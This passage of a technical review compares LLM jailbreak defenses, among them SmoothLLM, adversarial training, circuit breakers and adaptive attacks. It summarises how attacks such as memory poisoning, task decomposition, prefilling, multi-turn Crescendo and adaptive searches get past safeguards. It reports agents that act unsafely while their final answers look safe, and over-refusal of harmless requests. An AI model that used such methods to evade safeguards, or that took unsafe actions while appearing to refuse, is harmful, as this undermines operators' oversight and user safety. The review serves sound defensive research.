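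Zhang and colleagues compared 11 defenses on six open models. SmoothLLM lowered the share of harmful prompts that models accepted by less than one percentage point on three models and by at most four on the others. Self-Defend, which has a model examine the request before answering, lowered it to 2% or less on five of the six. But Self-Defend also fully refused more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts on Gemma 2 9B and noticeably reduced accuracy in subjects such as health and law.

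In that study, paraphrasing raised the acceptance of harmful prompts on five of the six models, including from 7.5% to 31.5% on Llama. Mia and colleagues also found that paraphrasing led to more harmful answers to undisguised requests, even though it stopped nearly all jailbreaks. Both results could be explained if rewording removes the attacker's disguise but also softens blunt requests that the model would have refused.

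Developers of competing defenses also report conflicting test results for SmoothLLM. *DoubtProbe* (2026) reports that SmoothLLM reduced attack success to very low levels on Qwen2.5-72B but refused many harmless requests. *SecurityLingua* (2025) reports that it refused only about 4% of queries on GPT-4. SmoothLLM's effect on refusals, quality and speed depends on how many characters it changes and how many copies it makes of each prompt, so comparisons that omit these settings are hard to interpret.

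### Safe answers from compromised agents

A judge that reads only an agent's final answer can miss harm the agent did earlier. The agent might search for restricted information, store a malicious instruction or send a message, and then refuse in its final answer. The judge would record this as a successful defense.

Mia and colleagues tested this with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and three attacks. TRACE breaks a harmful task into steps to influence the agent's planning. MINJA plants malicious entries in the agent's memory. AgenticRed automatically develops jailbreak prompts. The final column gives the share of unsafe memories for MINJA and the share of unsafe plans in all other rows.

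| Attack | Defense | Harmful final answers | Unsafe plans or memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.5% | 26.0% |
| TRACE | None | 11.5% | 91.5% |
| TRACE | Erase-and-check | 1.9% | 89.6% |
| TRACE | Self-Eval | 0% | 93.6% |
| MINJA | None | 17.3% | 93.2% |
| MINJA | Self-Eval | 0% | 95.7% |
| AgenticRed | None | 25.0% | 35.1% |
| AgenticRed | Self-Eval | 0% | 26.1% |

Under the TRACE attack, more than nine in ten plans were unsafe, but this was not visible in the final answers, slightly fewer of which were harmful than without the attack. Self-Eval removed every harmful final answer, but the shares of unsafe plans under TRACE and unsafe memories under MINJA were slightly higher with it. The share of unsafe plans fell only under AgenticRed. Under TRACE, Self-Eval also raised the response time from 122 to 503 seconds.

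The experiment's design partly explains this. In the XSTest runs, choosing a tool took about the same time under every defense, which suggests that the defenses acted only on the final answer. Such a defense acts too late to prevent the agent's searches. The agent test did not include SafeDecoding or SmoothLLM, but they would have the same limitation if an operator applied them only to the final answer.

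Applying a text defense to the tool step may not be enough either. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they sometimes refused a request in conversation but made the unsafe tool call when they could act. This happened with up to 66% of the requests they had refused. In four of the five models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model chose actions. Restoring that signal prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by removing the call instead of making it safe.

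In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models that process both images and text. Tools such as image zooming led to a relative increase of up to 68.7% in how often these models failed to refuse. Operators therefore have to test an agent's actions separately, for example by checking each tool call against a list of permitted operations.

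### How many people a false refusal rate affects

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. If a defense raises the over-refusal rate by two percentage points, it wrongly refuses another 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless requests.

With SmoothLLM, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 8% to 10% and the attack success rate fell from 34% to 20%. If all 1,000 harmful requests were jailbreaks like those in the test, SmoothLLM would prevent 140 harmful answers and wrongly refuse about 143 requests for each one it prevented.

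More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the drop in attack success and $f$ the rise in over-refusal. The share of additional refusals that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $\pi = 0.001$, $d = 0.14$ and $f = 0.02$, 0.7% of the new refusals are correct. For half of them to be correct, over-refusal could rise by at most 0.014 percentage points.

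This is the base-rate problem, which also affects medical screening and computer security. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the argument in security to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example for systems that detect deceptive calls and messages. If a detector prevents 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions, and one interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. If only one in 1,000 is an attack, the figure falls to 8.3%, and the detector must make a tenth as many false alarms to get back to about 47%.

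The calculation for SmoothLLM is deliberately pessimistic because it treats every harmless request like an XSTest prompt, and few real requests sound that dangerous. If 1% of harmless traffic resembled XSTest and the defense caused no other refusals, the two extra percentage points would produce about 200 wrongful refusals instead of 19,980. But XSTest can miss wrongful refusals of ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that a perplexity filter often refused harmless requests from real users, perhaps because language models also assign low probability to code, lists and typos.

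An operator therefore needs a false refusal rate measured on its own traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes the same argument about detectors that read a model's internal states. AUROC is a standard measure of how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts across all thresholds. A detector can score well on it and still catch few attacks at the very low false positive rate that a public chatbot needs. The paper recommends fixing that rate first, then reporting the share of each attack type that the detector catches.

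A defense can be worth using even when few of its refusals are correct. In the SmoothLLM example, the defense is worthwhile if preventing one harmful answer matters more than avoiding 143 wrongful refusals. That may be true for instructions for a biological weapon, but it probably isn't for mild insults. Handing flagged requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic does, makes each mistake less harmful.

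### Whether refusals are consistent

A user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question, but this only helps if the wording caused the refusal. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, using about 10,000 prompts. They took 2,000 harmless requests that sound risky, had five paraphrases written for each, and removed paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning.

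Their measure compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model accepted. For each pair, it combines three differences in how the model processes the text:

$$\text{score} = 0.4\,D + 0.1\,P + 0.5\,Q$$

$D$ is the difference between the tokens' embeddings, $P$ is the difference in the probabilities the model gives the tokens, and $Q$ is the difference in how improbable each prompt looks overall. The researchers call a refusal severely confusing if its average score is at least 0.75.

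A model's refusal rate doesn't measure how confusing its refusals are. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B refused almost the same number of prompts, 499 and 500 (4.7% each), but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals (about 204) were severely confusing, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's (two). OpenAI's o3 refused more often, 8.2% of the time, and 29.7% of its refusals were severely confusing.

However, the score measures consistency only indirectly, since it does not count how often a model accepts one version of a request and refuses another. The accepted prompts used for comparison need not be paraphrases of the refused one, and the method sets no minimum similarity. Llama 2 13B refused 62% of all prompts, which left fewer accepted prompts nearby, and that alone could have raised its score. The comparison between Mistral and Qwen avoids this problem because their refusal rates match.

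*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) provides more direct evidence that a prompt's wording affects refusals. When asked to judge whether a text was offensive, models refused more often if the prompt did not insist on an answer. With the least insistent wording, Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 39.7%. The wording made little difference when models judged whether one sentence follows from another.

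Training on stock refusals may be one reason models refuse harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful refused fewer harmless requests and reacted less to isolated risky words than models trained on standard refusal statements. SafeDecoding may have the same problem, since its expert learns from a few dozen explicit refusals, but the study did not test it.

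Anonto and colleagues suggest using their measure on jailbreak defenses too, but they tested it only on models without a defense. SmoothLLM would be an obvious candidate because it changes characters at random, so it could refuse a harmless request on one attempt and answer it on the next. SafeDecoding with greedy decoding would change its answer only if the user changed the wording.

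## Adversarial training and circuit breakers

Most of the defenses so far add computation to every answer. A developer can instead change the model's weights in advance so that it resists jailbreaks under ordinary decoding. Adversarial training attacks the model during training and teaches it to refuse anyway. Circuit breakers train the model so that its internal states are disrupted when it begins to produce harmful text. Like the reset token, this behavior is learned in training and takes effect during generation.

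Unlike a decoding-time defense, this protection comes with the weights when someone downloads an open-weight model, although fine-tuning may still remove it.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training comes from image classification. At each training step, the developer searches for the change to the input that increases the model's error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error:

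$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct output, $\theta$ the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ the error. $T(x)$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. The search for attacks has to continue throughout training, because an attack that works on the old weights may fail on the new ones.

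With jailbreaks, the attacker wants a particular output. Each training example therefore has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The search looks for the change $\delta^*$ that makes $\hat y$ most likely, and training then minimizes

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*) \;+\; \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*)$$

The first term, the "toward" loss, makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second, the "away" loss, makes the harmful answer less likely. Developers usually add ordinary conversations to the training data, since a model could otherwise lower both losses by refusing everything.

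Searching for the suffix takes most of the computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. A program can't change a token slightly and check whether the attack improves, as it can with the brightness of a pixel. GCG uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens, but it still has to run the model on hundreds of candidates at every step. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) reports that one GCG attack on a model with seven billion weights takes 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor.

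### R2D2: training on GCG attacks

HarmBench is mainly a benchmark for attacks and defenses, but the same paper introduces R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2 saves time by reusing attacks. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and takes these steps at each update:

1. It picks eight prompts at random and improves each with five GCG steps against the current weights.
2. It adjusts the weights using the toward loss, an away loss and a loss on ordinary conversations.
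3. After every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Building eight new attacks for each of the run's 500 updates would have taken about 1,330 GPU hours, at 20 minutes per attack. The run took 128 GPU hours (16 hours on eight A100s).

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been among the most robust models. The improvement was smaller for attacks very different from GCG, such as PAIR and TAP.

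Later tests in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) showed that training R2D2 on one kind of attack had not taught it to recognize harmful requests in general. GCG succeeded against the model 7.8% of the time, but PAIR succeeded 59.9% of the time and prefilling 46.9%.

The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench in both papers, but the papers give different scores for the comparison model, Mistral 7B Instruct. Mazeika and colleagues report 6.5 and Zou and colleagues 7.6, so R2D2's loss of capability is either 8% or 21%, depending on which baseline is right. Some of the loss may come from the conversation data, because the two models had different training after the base version.

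R2D2 also caused over-refusal. Zou and colleagues sent each model 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The R2D2 model refused 10.6% of them, while Mistral Instruct refused 2.0%.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) found that the R2D2 model wouldn't tell a story when ordered to, but did so when asked politely. This is probably because most harmful requests in the training data are commands, and the model had learned to refuse commands. Harmful requests also got through when they were polite. Standard benchmarks can miss the refusals of harmless requests because many leave out the chat template, the markers that format a prompt as a conversation, and the model refused far less without it.

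### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search over text altogether. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), changes the numbers in each token's embedding. If $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of token $i$, the attacked prompt is

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\; \dots,\; E(v_n)+\delta_n \qquad \text{with } \|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon$$

The limit $\epsilon$ was 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The changed embeddings usually match no real token, so nobody could type the attack. But embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so the gradient directly gives a direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. CAT takes ten gradient steps.

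Each CAT attack needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the model. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and five backward passes for its five GCG steps, about 128 times as many in total. One weight update on Mistral took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 26 minutes with R2D2.

The paper's headline figure, a 299-fold saving over the whole run, is less reliable because it is based on 2,000 updates for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 updates and the paper's other assumptions, the saving would be about 75-fold.

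A second version, CAPO, replaces the two losses with preference training similar to DPO. It compares the model under attack with the original model when not under attack. This discourages large changes and makes the ordinary conversation data unnecessary.

Resistance to perturbations that nobody can type often carried over to text attacks. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against a CAT version of Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on Mistral, and 40% of the time against the R2D2 model. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted every GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attack after CAPO training. Fine-tuning Gemma in the same way but without the perturbations did not make it more robust, so the perturbations matter.

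PAIR still succeeded often against the CAT versions of Mistral and Phi-3-mini. PAIR rewrites the whole request, which may move it much further from the original than a small change to each embedding would. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so even a model that resisted all of them could have a true attack success rate of about 7%.

Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is what a sample of four models would give, so this is weak evidence for replacing GCG with embedding attacks, which take less compute.

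The CAT version of Zephyr did slightly worse than the R2D2 model on standard benchmarks but refused far fewer of 40 harmless commands. The developer can choose the balance between robustness and usefulness through $\epsilon$, the size of the perturbations. Among seven versions of Gemma trained with different settings, larger perturbations generally made the model more robust and less useful, and at one extreme it had no measurable usefulness.

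### Perturbing the hidden states

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further into the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into an early part $f$, which turns the prompt into hidden states, and a later part $g$, which turns those states into an answer. The attack looks for a bounded change to the hidden states that makes the harmful answer $\hat y$ likely:

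$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\; \hat y\big)$$

The model learns to refuse even when an attack perturbs its hidden states. Sheshadri and colleagues reason that hidden states represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so one perturbation might stand in for many differently worded jailbreaks. For Llama 2, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together. They perturbed only the prompt's hidden states, because the harmful and safe answers contain different tokens.

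The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. The middle column shows refusal training with toward and away losses but no perturbations. The last column adds perturbations of both the embeddings and the hidden states, so it doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing the hidden states. "Many-shot" fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers and adds a GCG suffix.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
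|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement against prefilling, GCG and the many-shot attack. The perturbations helped most clearly against PAIR, which was slightly more successful after refusal training alone. Compared with refusal training alone, the perturbations lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 percentage points but caused almost no over-refusal, even though the harmless requests imitated the style of the harmful ones. The attack success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge classified as harmful were harmless.

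Each run took less than 12 hours on one GPU. For Llama 2, R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes through the model as this method, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. Counting passes exaggerates the practical saving, probably because a GPU can evaluate many GCG candidates at once.

### How circuit breakers work

Adversarial training teaches the model to refuse under attack, whereas circuit breakers act if an attack gets past the model's refusals, which they leave unchanged. Zou and colleagues argue that developers cannot anticipate every attack, but harmful answers have similar internal representations whichever prompt produces them.

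The training data consists of a circuit breaker set and a retain set. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text, which the researchers generated with an uncensored model. For a model that already refuses harmful requests, they remove the request from some examples and keep only the answer, so that training acts on the harmful text rather than the refusal mechanism. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless questions from XSTest and, for Llama 3, some refusals. Because XSTest is part of the training data, it cannot fairly measure over-refusal in these models.

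Let $h_{\text{orig}}(x)$ be the hidden states of the frozen original model on text $x$, and $h_{\text{cb}}(x)$ those of the model in training. The rerouting loss applies to harmful text $x_s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{h_{\text{orig}}(x_s)\cdot h_{\text{cb}}(x_s)}{\|h_{\text{orig}}(x_s)\|\,\|h_{\text{cb}}(x_s)\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two states. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The retain loss applies to harmless text $x_r$ and penalizes any movement away from the original state:

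$$\mathcal{L}_r = \big\|h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the rerouting and retain losses. At step $t$ of $T$, the rerouting loss has weight $\alpha(1 - t/2T)$ and the retain loss has weight $\alpha t/2T$, so the rerouting loss has the larger weight until the end of training, when the two are equal. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA weights only in layers 0 to 20.

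### Why the output becomes incoherent

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the model computes each token's logit by taking the dot product of the state and a fixed vector for that token. Partway through a harmful recipe, the original state is (1, 0). The token vectors are (4, 0) for "Heat", which continues the recipe, (−4, 0) for "Sorry", (0, 1) for "purple" and (0, −1) for "seven". The table gives the token probabilities for three possible states.

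| State | Angle to original | Rerouting loss | Heat | Sorry | purple | seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 1 | 96.4% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| (0, 1) | 90° | 0 | 19.7% | 19.7% | 53.4% | 7.2% |
| (−1, 0) | 180° | 0 | 0.03% | 96.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Training starts near 0° and turns the state away from its original direction. The loss reaches zero at 90°, so training stops turning the state there. The next step of the recipe is no longer the most likely output, but neither is a refusal, and an unrelated word is most likely instead. A refusal at 180° would also have zero loss, but nothing in the formula pushes the state that far. If the state had turned the other way, to (0, −1), "seven" would have been the most likely word.

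Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so many directions are at a right angle to the original. The unchanged later layers receive states unlike those they learned to process, and each odd token becomes context for the next, so the answer tends to turn into gibberish. Zou and colleagues therefore looked for improbable text as well as refusal phrases when counting refusals.

A user whose harmless request triggers the circuit breaker may get nonsense with no explanation. Zou and colleagues suggest that an operator could detect the disrupted states, stop the answer and display a message. They also mention steering the states toward a refusal or an end-of-sequence token, but leave this to future work.

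### Original results for circuit breakers

The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests, as judged by the benchmark's classifier with some checks by hand. The average covers ten tests, including three not listed. The embedding attack resembles the one in CAT but has no limit on the size of the change.

| Test | Mistral, original | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, original | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
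|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| TAP | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of ten | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
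| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| WildChat refusals | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it was trained on, and against requests translated into other languages, which succeeded 4.7% of the time against R2D2 and 7.3% against circuit breakers. Circuit breakers protected against a much wider range of attacks and lowered the MT-Bench score by less than 1%. The prefilling result is the most informative, because in that attack the harmful answer has already been started for the model.

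Over-refusal is the weak point for Llama 3. Refusals rose from about 11 to 31 in 500 harmless requests, or four more in every 100. On real traffic, the same increase would be about 80 times the total refusal rate Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's final classifier system. The samples and counting methods differ, but a gap that large still matters.

Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with a monitor that leaves the model unchanged. They trained small classifiers to recognize harmful hidden states and replaced the answer with a refusal if the classifier flagged any token. With thresholds set to give similar over-refusal, the better classifier reduced the average success rate across five tests from 80.6% to 14.3% on Mistral and from 32.6% to 6.8% on Llama 3. Circuit breakers reduced it to 11.2% and 3.1%. A decoding-time monitor trained on the same data can thus provide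 much of the protection, although the attackers did not optimize against it.

Circuit breakers can also prevent harmful actions by agents. In a test with 100 harmful requests, Llama 3 made the requested tool call 82% of the time when the researchers forced its answer to begin with the tool's name. With circuit breakers trained on examples of tool use, it did so 14% of the time. Its score on a benchmark of ordinary tool use did not fall.

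### Stronger embedding attacks

Within weeks of the paper's release, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding attack with a better optimizer and a more meaningful starting text. They also generated 20 answers to each request during the search instead of testing only the final attack.

| Embedding attack | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
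| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimizer and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the fairer comparison with the original test, because 20 answers give the attacker 20 chances. Even that row shows that the original test greatly underestimated the attack.

Schwinn and Geisler stress that models without circuit breakers share this weakness. Their attack also succeeded every time on standard versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. The attack requires access to the model's weights, so it is unrealistic for a model that users can reach only through a company's interface. They recommend it mainly as a sanity check, since an attack that can change the embeddings without limit should nearly always work, so a low success rate suggests a weak search.

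### Conversations with several turns

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that need only a chat window. Experienced testers at Scale AI, a data company, attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. These included the circuit breaker model, a model with latent adversarial training, and Cygnet, a closed model that combines circuit breakers with other controls on its internal states. Up to three testers could try each request, with up to 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes.

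Human testers got Cygnet to answer 70.4% of the 240 harmful requests. In the paper that introduced Cygnet, only the embedding attack had worked, with a success rate of 7.9%. On the three open models, the human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Their successful attacks took an average of 14 minutes against the circuit breaker model and 17 minutes against the model with latent adversarial training. About 92% of the successful attacks needed more than one turn.

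Li and colleagues caution against comparing human testers directly with automated attacks, since the testers had more freedom and several attempts. Even so, automated tests were poor predictors of how the defenses ranked against people. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than the ordinary circuit breaker model did, but human testers broke it more often.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) looked inside the model to find out why these attacks work. They used Crescendo, an attack that approaches a forbidden topic gradually through questions that seem harmless. An automated version succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit breaker model, only slightly less often than against the original Llama 3. The language model that scored the attacks was sometimes wrong, so the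 researchers carried out five attacks by hand for closer study.

They trained a classifier on single-turn examples to distinguish the model's states on harmful text from those on harmless text. It was 99.9% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then gave the model the same harmful final answer after different amounts of the preceding conversation. The more turns they included, the fewer of the answer's tokens the classifier labeled harmful, usually with a sharp drop when they added the second-to-last turn.

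This suggests why the circuit breaker fails to trigger. Its training moved the states that harmful text produces in single-turn examples, but a long, innocent-looking conversation puts the same text closer to the states that the retain loss keeps in place. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations. The finding could also matter for decoding-time monitors such as TrajGuard, which learns its harmful and harmless regions from individual instructions.

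When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single prompt, the classifier's results were nearly identical, so the number of turns is not essential. Adding multi-turn examples to the training data might help, but they would have to cover many kinds of misleading context. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defenses, including circuit breakers.

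### Versions from 2025 and 2026

Most later work on adversarial training is meant to combine the efficiency of embedding attacks with better protection against real text. *MixAT* (2025) adds some attacks made of actual tokens to the continuous ones. This addresses CAT's weakness against PAIR, since a rephrased request can lie outside the small region around the original embeddings. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO.

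The same paper describes a 2025 finding that training on attack suffixes of a given length can protect against quadratically longer ones. If this scaling holds, doubling the suffix length in training would roughly quadruple the length the model is protected against, so developers could train on short suffixes, which are easier to find.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) addresses why training on perturbed embeddings should help against attacks written in text. It proves that, for a simplified transformer, an upper bound on the error under attack falls as the training perturbations get larger. This fits the experiments with $\epsilon$, but the result may not hold for a chatbot. The paper also adds a regularizer, an extra term in the training loss, and tests the modified training method on six language models against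 six jailbreaks.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to further reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. It draws on methods that learn low-rank changes to hidden states, which have far fewer trainable parameters than the full weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention two methods from 2025 that modify the rerouting and retain losses used in circuit breakers.

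### A fixed cost for each version

All these methods do their extra computation during training instead of when the model answers. Zou and colleagues trained their circuit breakers in 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one A100. The finished model answers at its normal speed, without a second model or extra copies of the prompt.

If a decoding-time defense adds 0.1 seconds of GPU time to each answer, then after 12,000 answers it has used more computation than training the circuit breakers did. It passes the 128 GPU hours used to train R2D2 after about 4.6 million answers, a number that a popular chatbot can reach quickly.

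The final training run is only part of the one-time work. At 3.2 seconds per update, CAPO's 360 updates would take about 19 minutes, but Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 GPU hours for all their experiments. A developer also has to collect harmful examples, find suitable settings and check the trained model for lost capability and over-refusal.

The developer has to repeat much of this work with every repair. If testers find that long conversations bypass the defense, the developer has to add new examples, retrain the model and repeat the checks, because retraining may also change answers unrelated to the attack. The developer can retrain a separate streaming guard or adjust its threshold without changing the main model. A trained-in defense has no such threshold, so an operator who wants stricter protection for one group of users needs a second version of the model or another safeguard.

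## Both kinds of defense against attackers who adapt

Most of the success rates for both kinds of defense were measured with static attacks. A real attacker can try prompts on the defended system and keep the ones that work. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that an attacker who knows about a defense will probably optimize against it, so static tests can overstate the protection.

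### Twelve defenses under stronger attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, measured how large this effect can be. The researchers attacked 12 defenses with gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an automated search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They considered three levels of access, in which the attacker can see the model's weights, its output scores or only its text. For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power.

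| Defense | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupt internal states during harmful output | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 100% |
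| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares the tool calls from two runs | 95% |

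Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues tested only RPO and circuit breakers against jailbreaks, using requests from HarmBench, and tested the others against prompt injections. They used a different procedure for each defense, so readers cannot use the table to rank the defenses.

The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time with only feedback from the defended system, and 95% of the time when the attacker also knew the full design. Most of its success therefore came from repeated attempts, so keeping the design secret would not have made MELON secure. In the attacks on the detectors, however, the search also used each detector's confidence score, which an operator could withhold.

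Nasr and colleagues conclude that small static tests are misleading, and that a defense that survives an automated attack may still fail against a better one. On a selected subset of the tests, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. They warn that attacks can fool automated judges, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

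The result for circuit breakers is weaker evidence about other trained-in defenses. Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with methods that train on existing attacks, but Zou and colleagues trained theirs on harmful text, not attack prompts. Nasr and colleagues also note that image models gained meaningful robustness only from training that searches for new attacks as the weights change. R2D2 and continuous adversarial training do this, but neither is among the 12 defenses tested.

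None of the 12 defenses in the study changes token probabilities, votes over altered prompts or uses a reset token. MELON comes closest to voting because it compares two runs, but it compares their tool calls rather than their answers. The study therefore does not test decoding-time defenses, though it is a reason to doubt the low attack success rates reported for them.

### Adaptive tests of decoding-time defenses

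The table collects the adaptive tests that do exist. A dash means that the budget is unclear.

| Defense | Attacker's access | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Weights, through a substitute defense | – | No better than ordinary GCG |
| SmoothLLM | Queries, using PAIR | 50 requests on Vicuna | 48% |
| Semantic smoothing | Queries, using PAIR | 50 requests on Vicuna | 34% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing | Queries, using PAIR | – | 12% on Qwen2.5 |
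| Reset token | Weights | Up to one H100 hour per prompt | 21% on Llama, 27.5% on Gemma |
| RLBF | Weights, same attack as for the reset token | – | 4.3% to 4.7% |
| SecureSD | Knowledge of the protected opening | 200 prompt injections | 39.5% on Qwen3, 45% on Llama |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 prototype | Chat and knowledge of the design | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak at half the detail |
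| Constitutional Classifiers++, final system | Chat | About 1,736 hours | One high-risk jailbreak, none universal |

A low attack success rate can mean a strong defense or a weak attack. The tests of Anthropic's classifiers are the most convincing because many people attacked a live system for a long time. But the 2025 prototype refused too many requests to be usable, and outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the version before the final one.

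Neither Xu and colleagues nor any independent team appears to have published an adaptive test of SafeDecoding. Independent teams have tested it with standard attacks such as AutoDAN, which succeeded 66% of the time in the AISafetyLab comparison. The main experiments for RESTA, SafeProbing, TrajGuard, SEAT and TERM also lack an adaptive test.

SmoothLLM has had more scrutiny, but no fully independent adaptive test seems to exist. Robey and colleagues call adaptive tests the "gold standard" and ran one themselves, against a substitute for their defense. The two adaptive PAIR tests, one on Vicuna and one on Qwen2.5, come from researchers presenting competing defenses. *CCJA* (2025), which introduces a new attack, reports that SmoothLLM works well against GCG but poorly against coherent prompts such as AutoDAN's.

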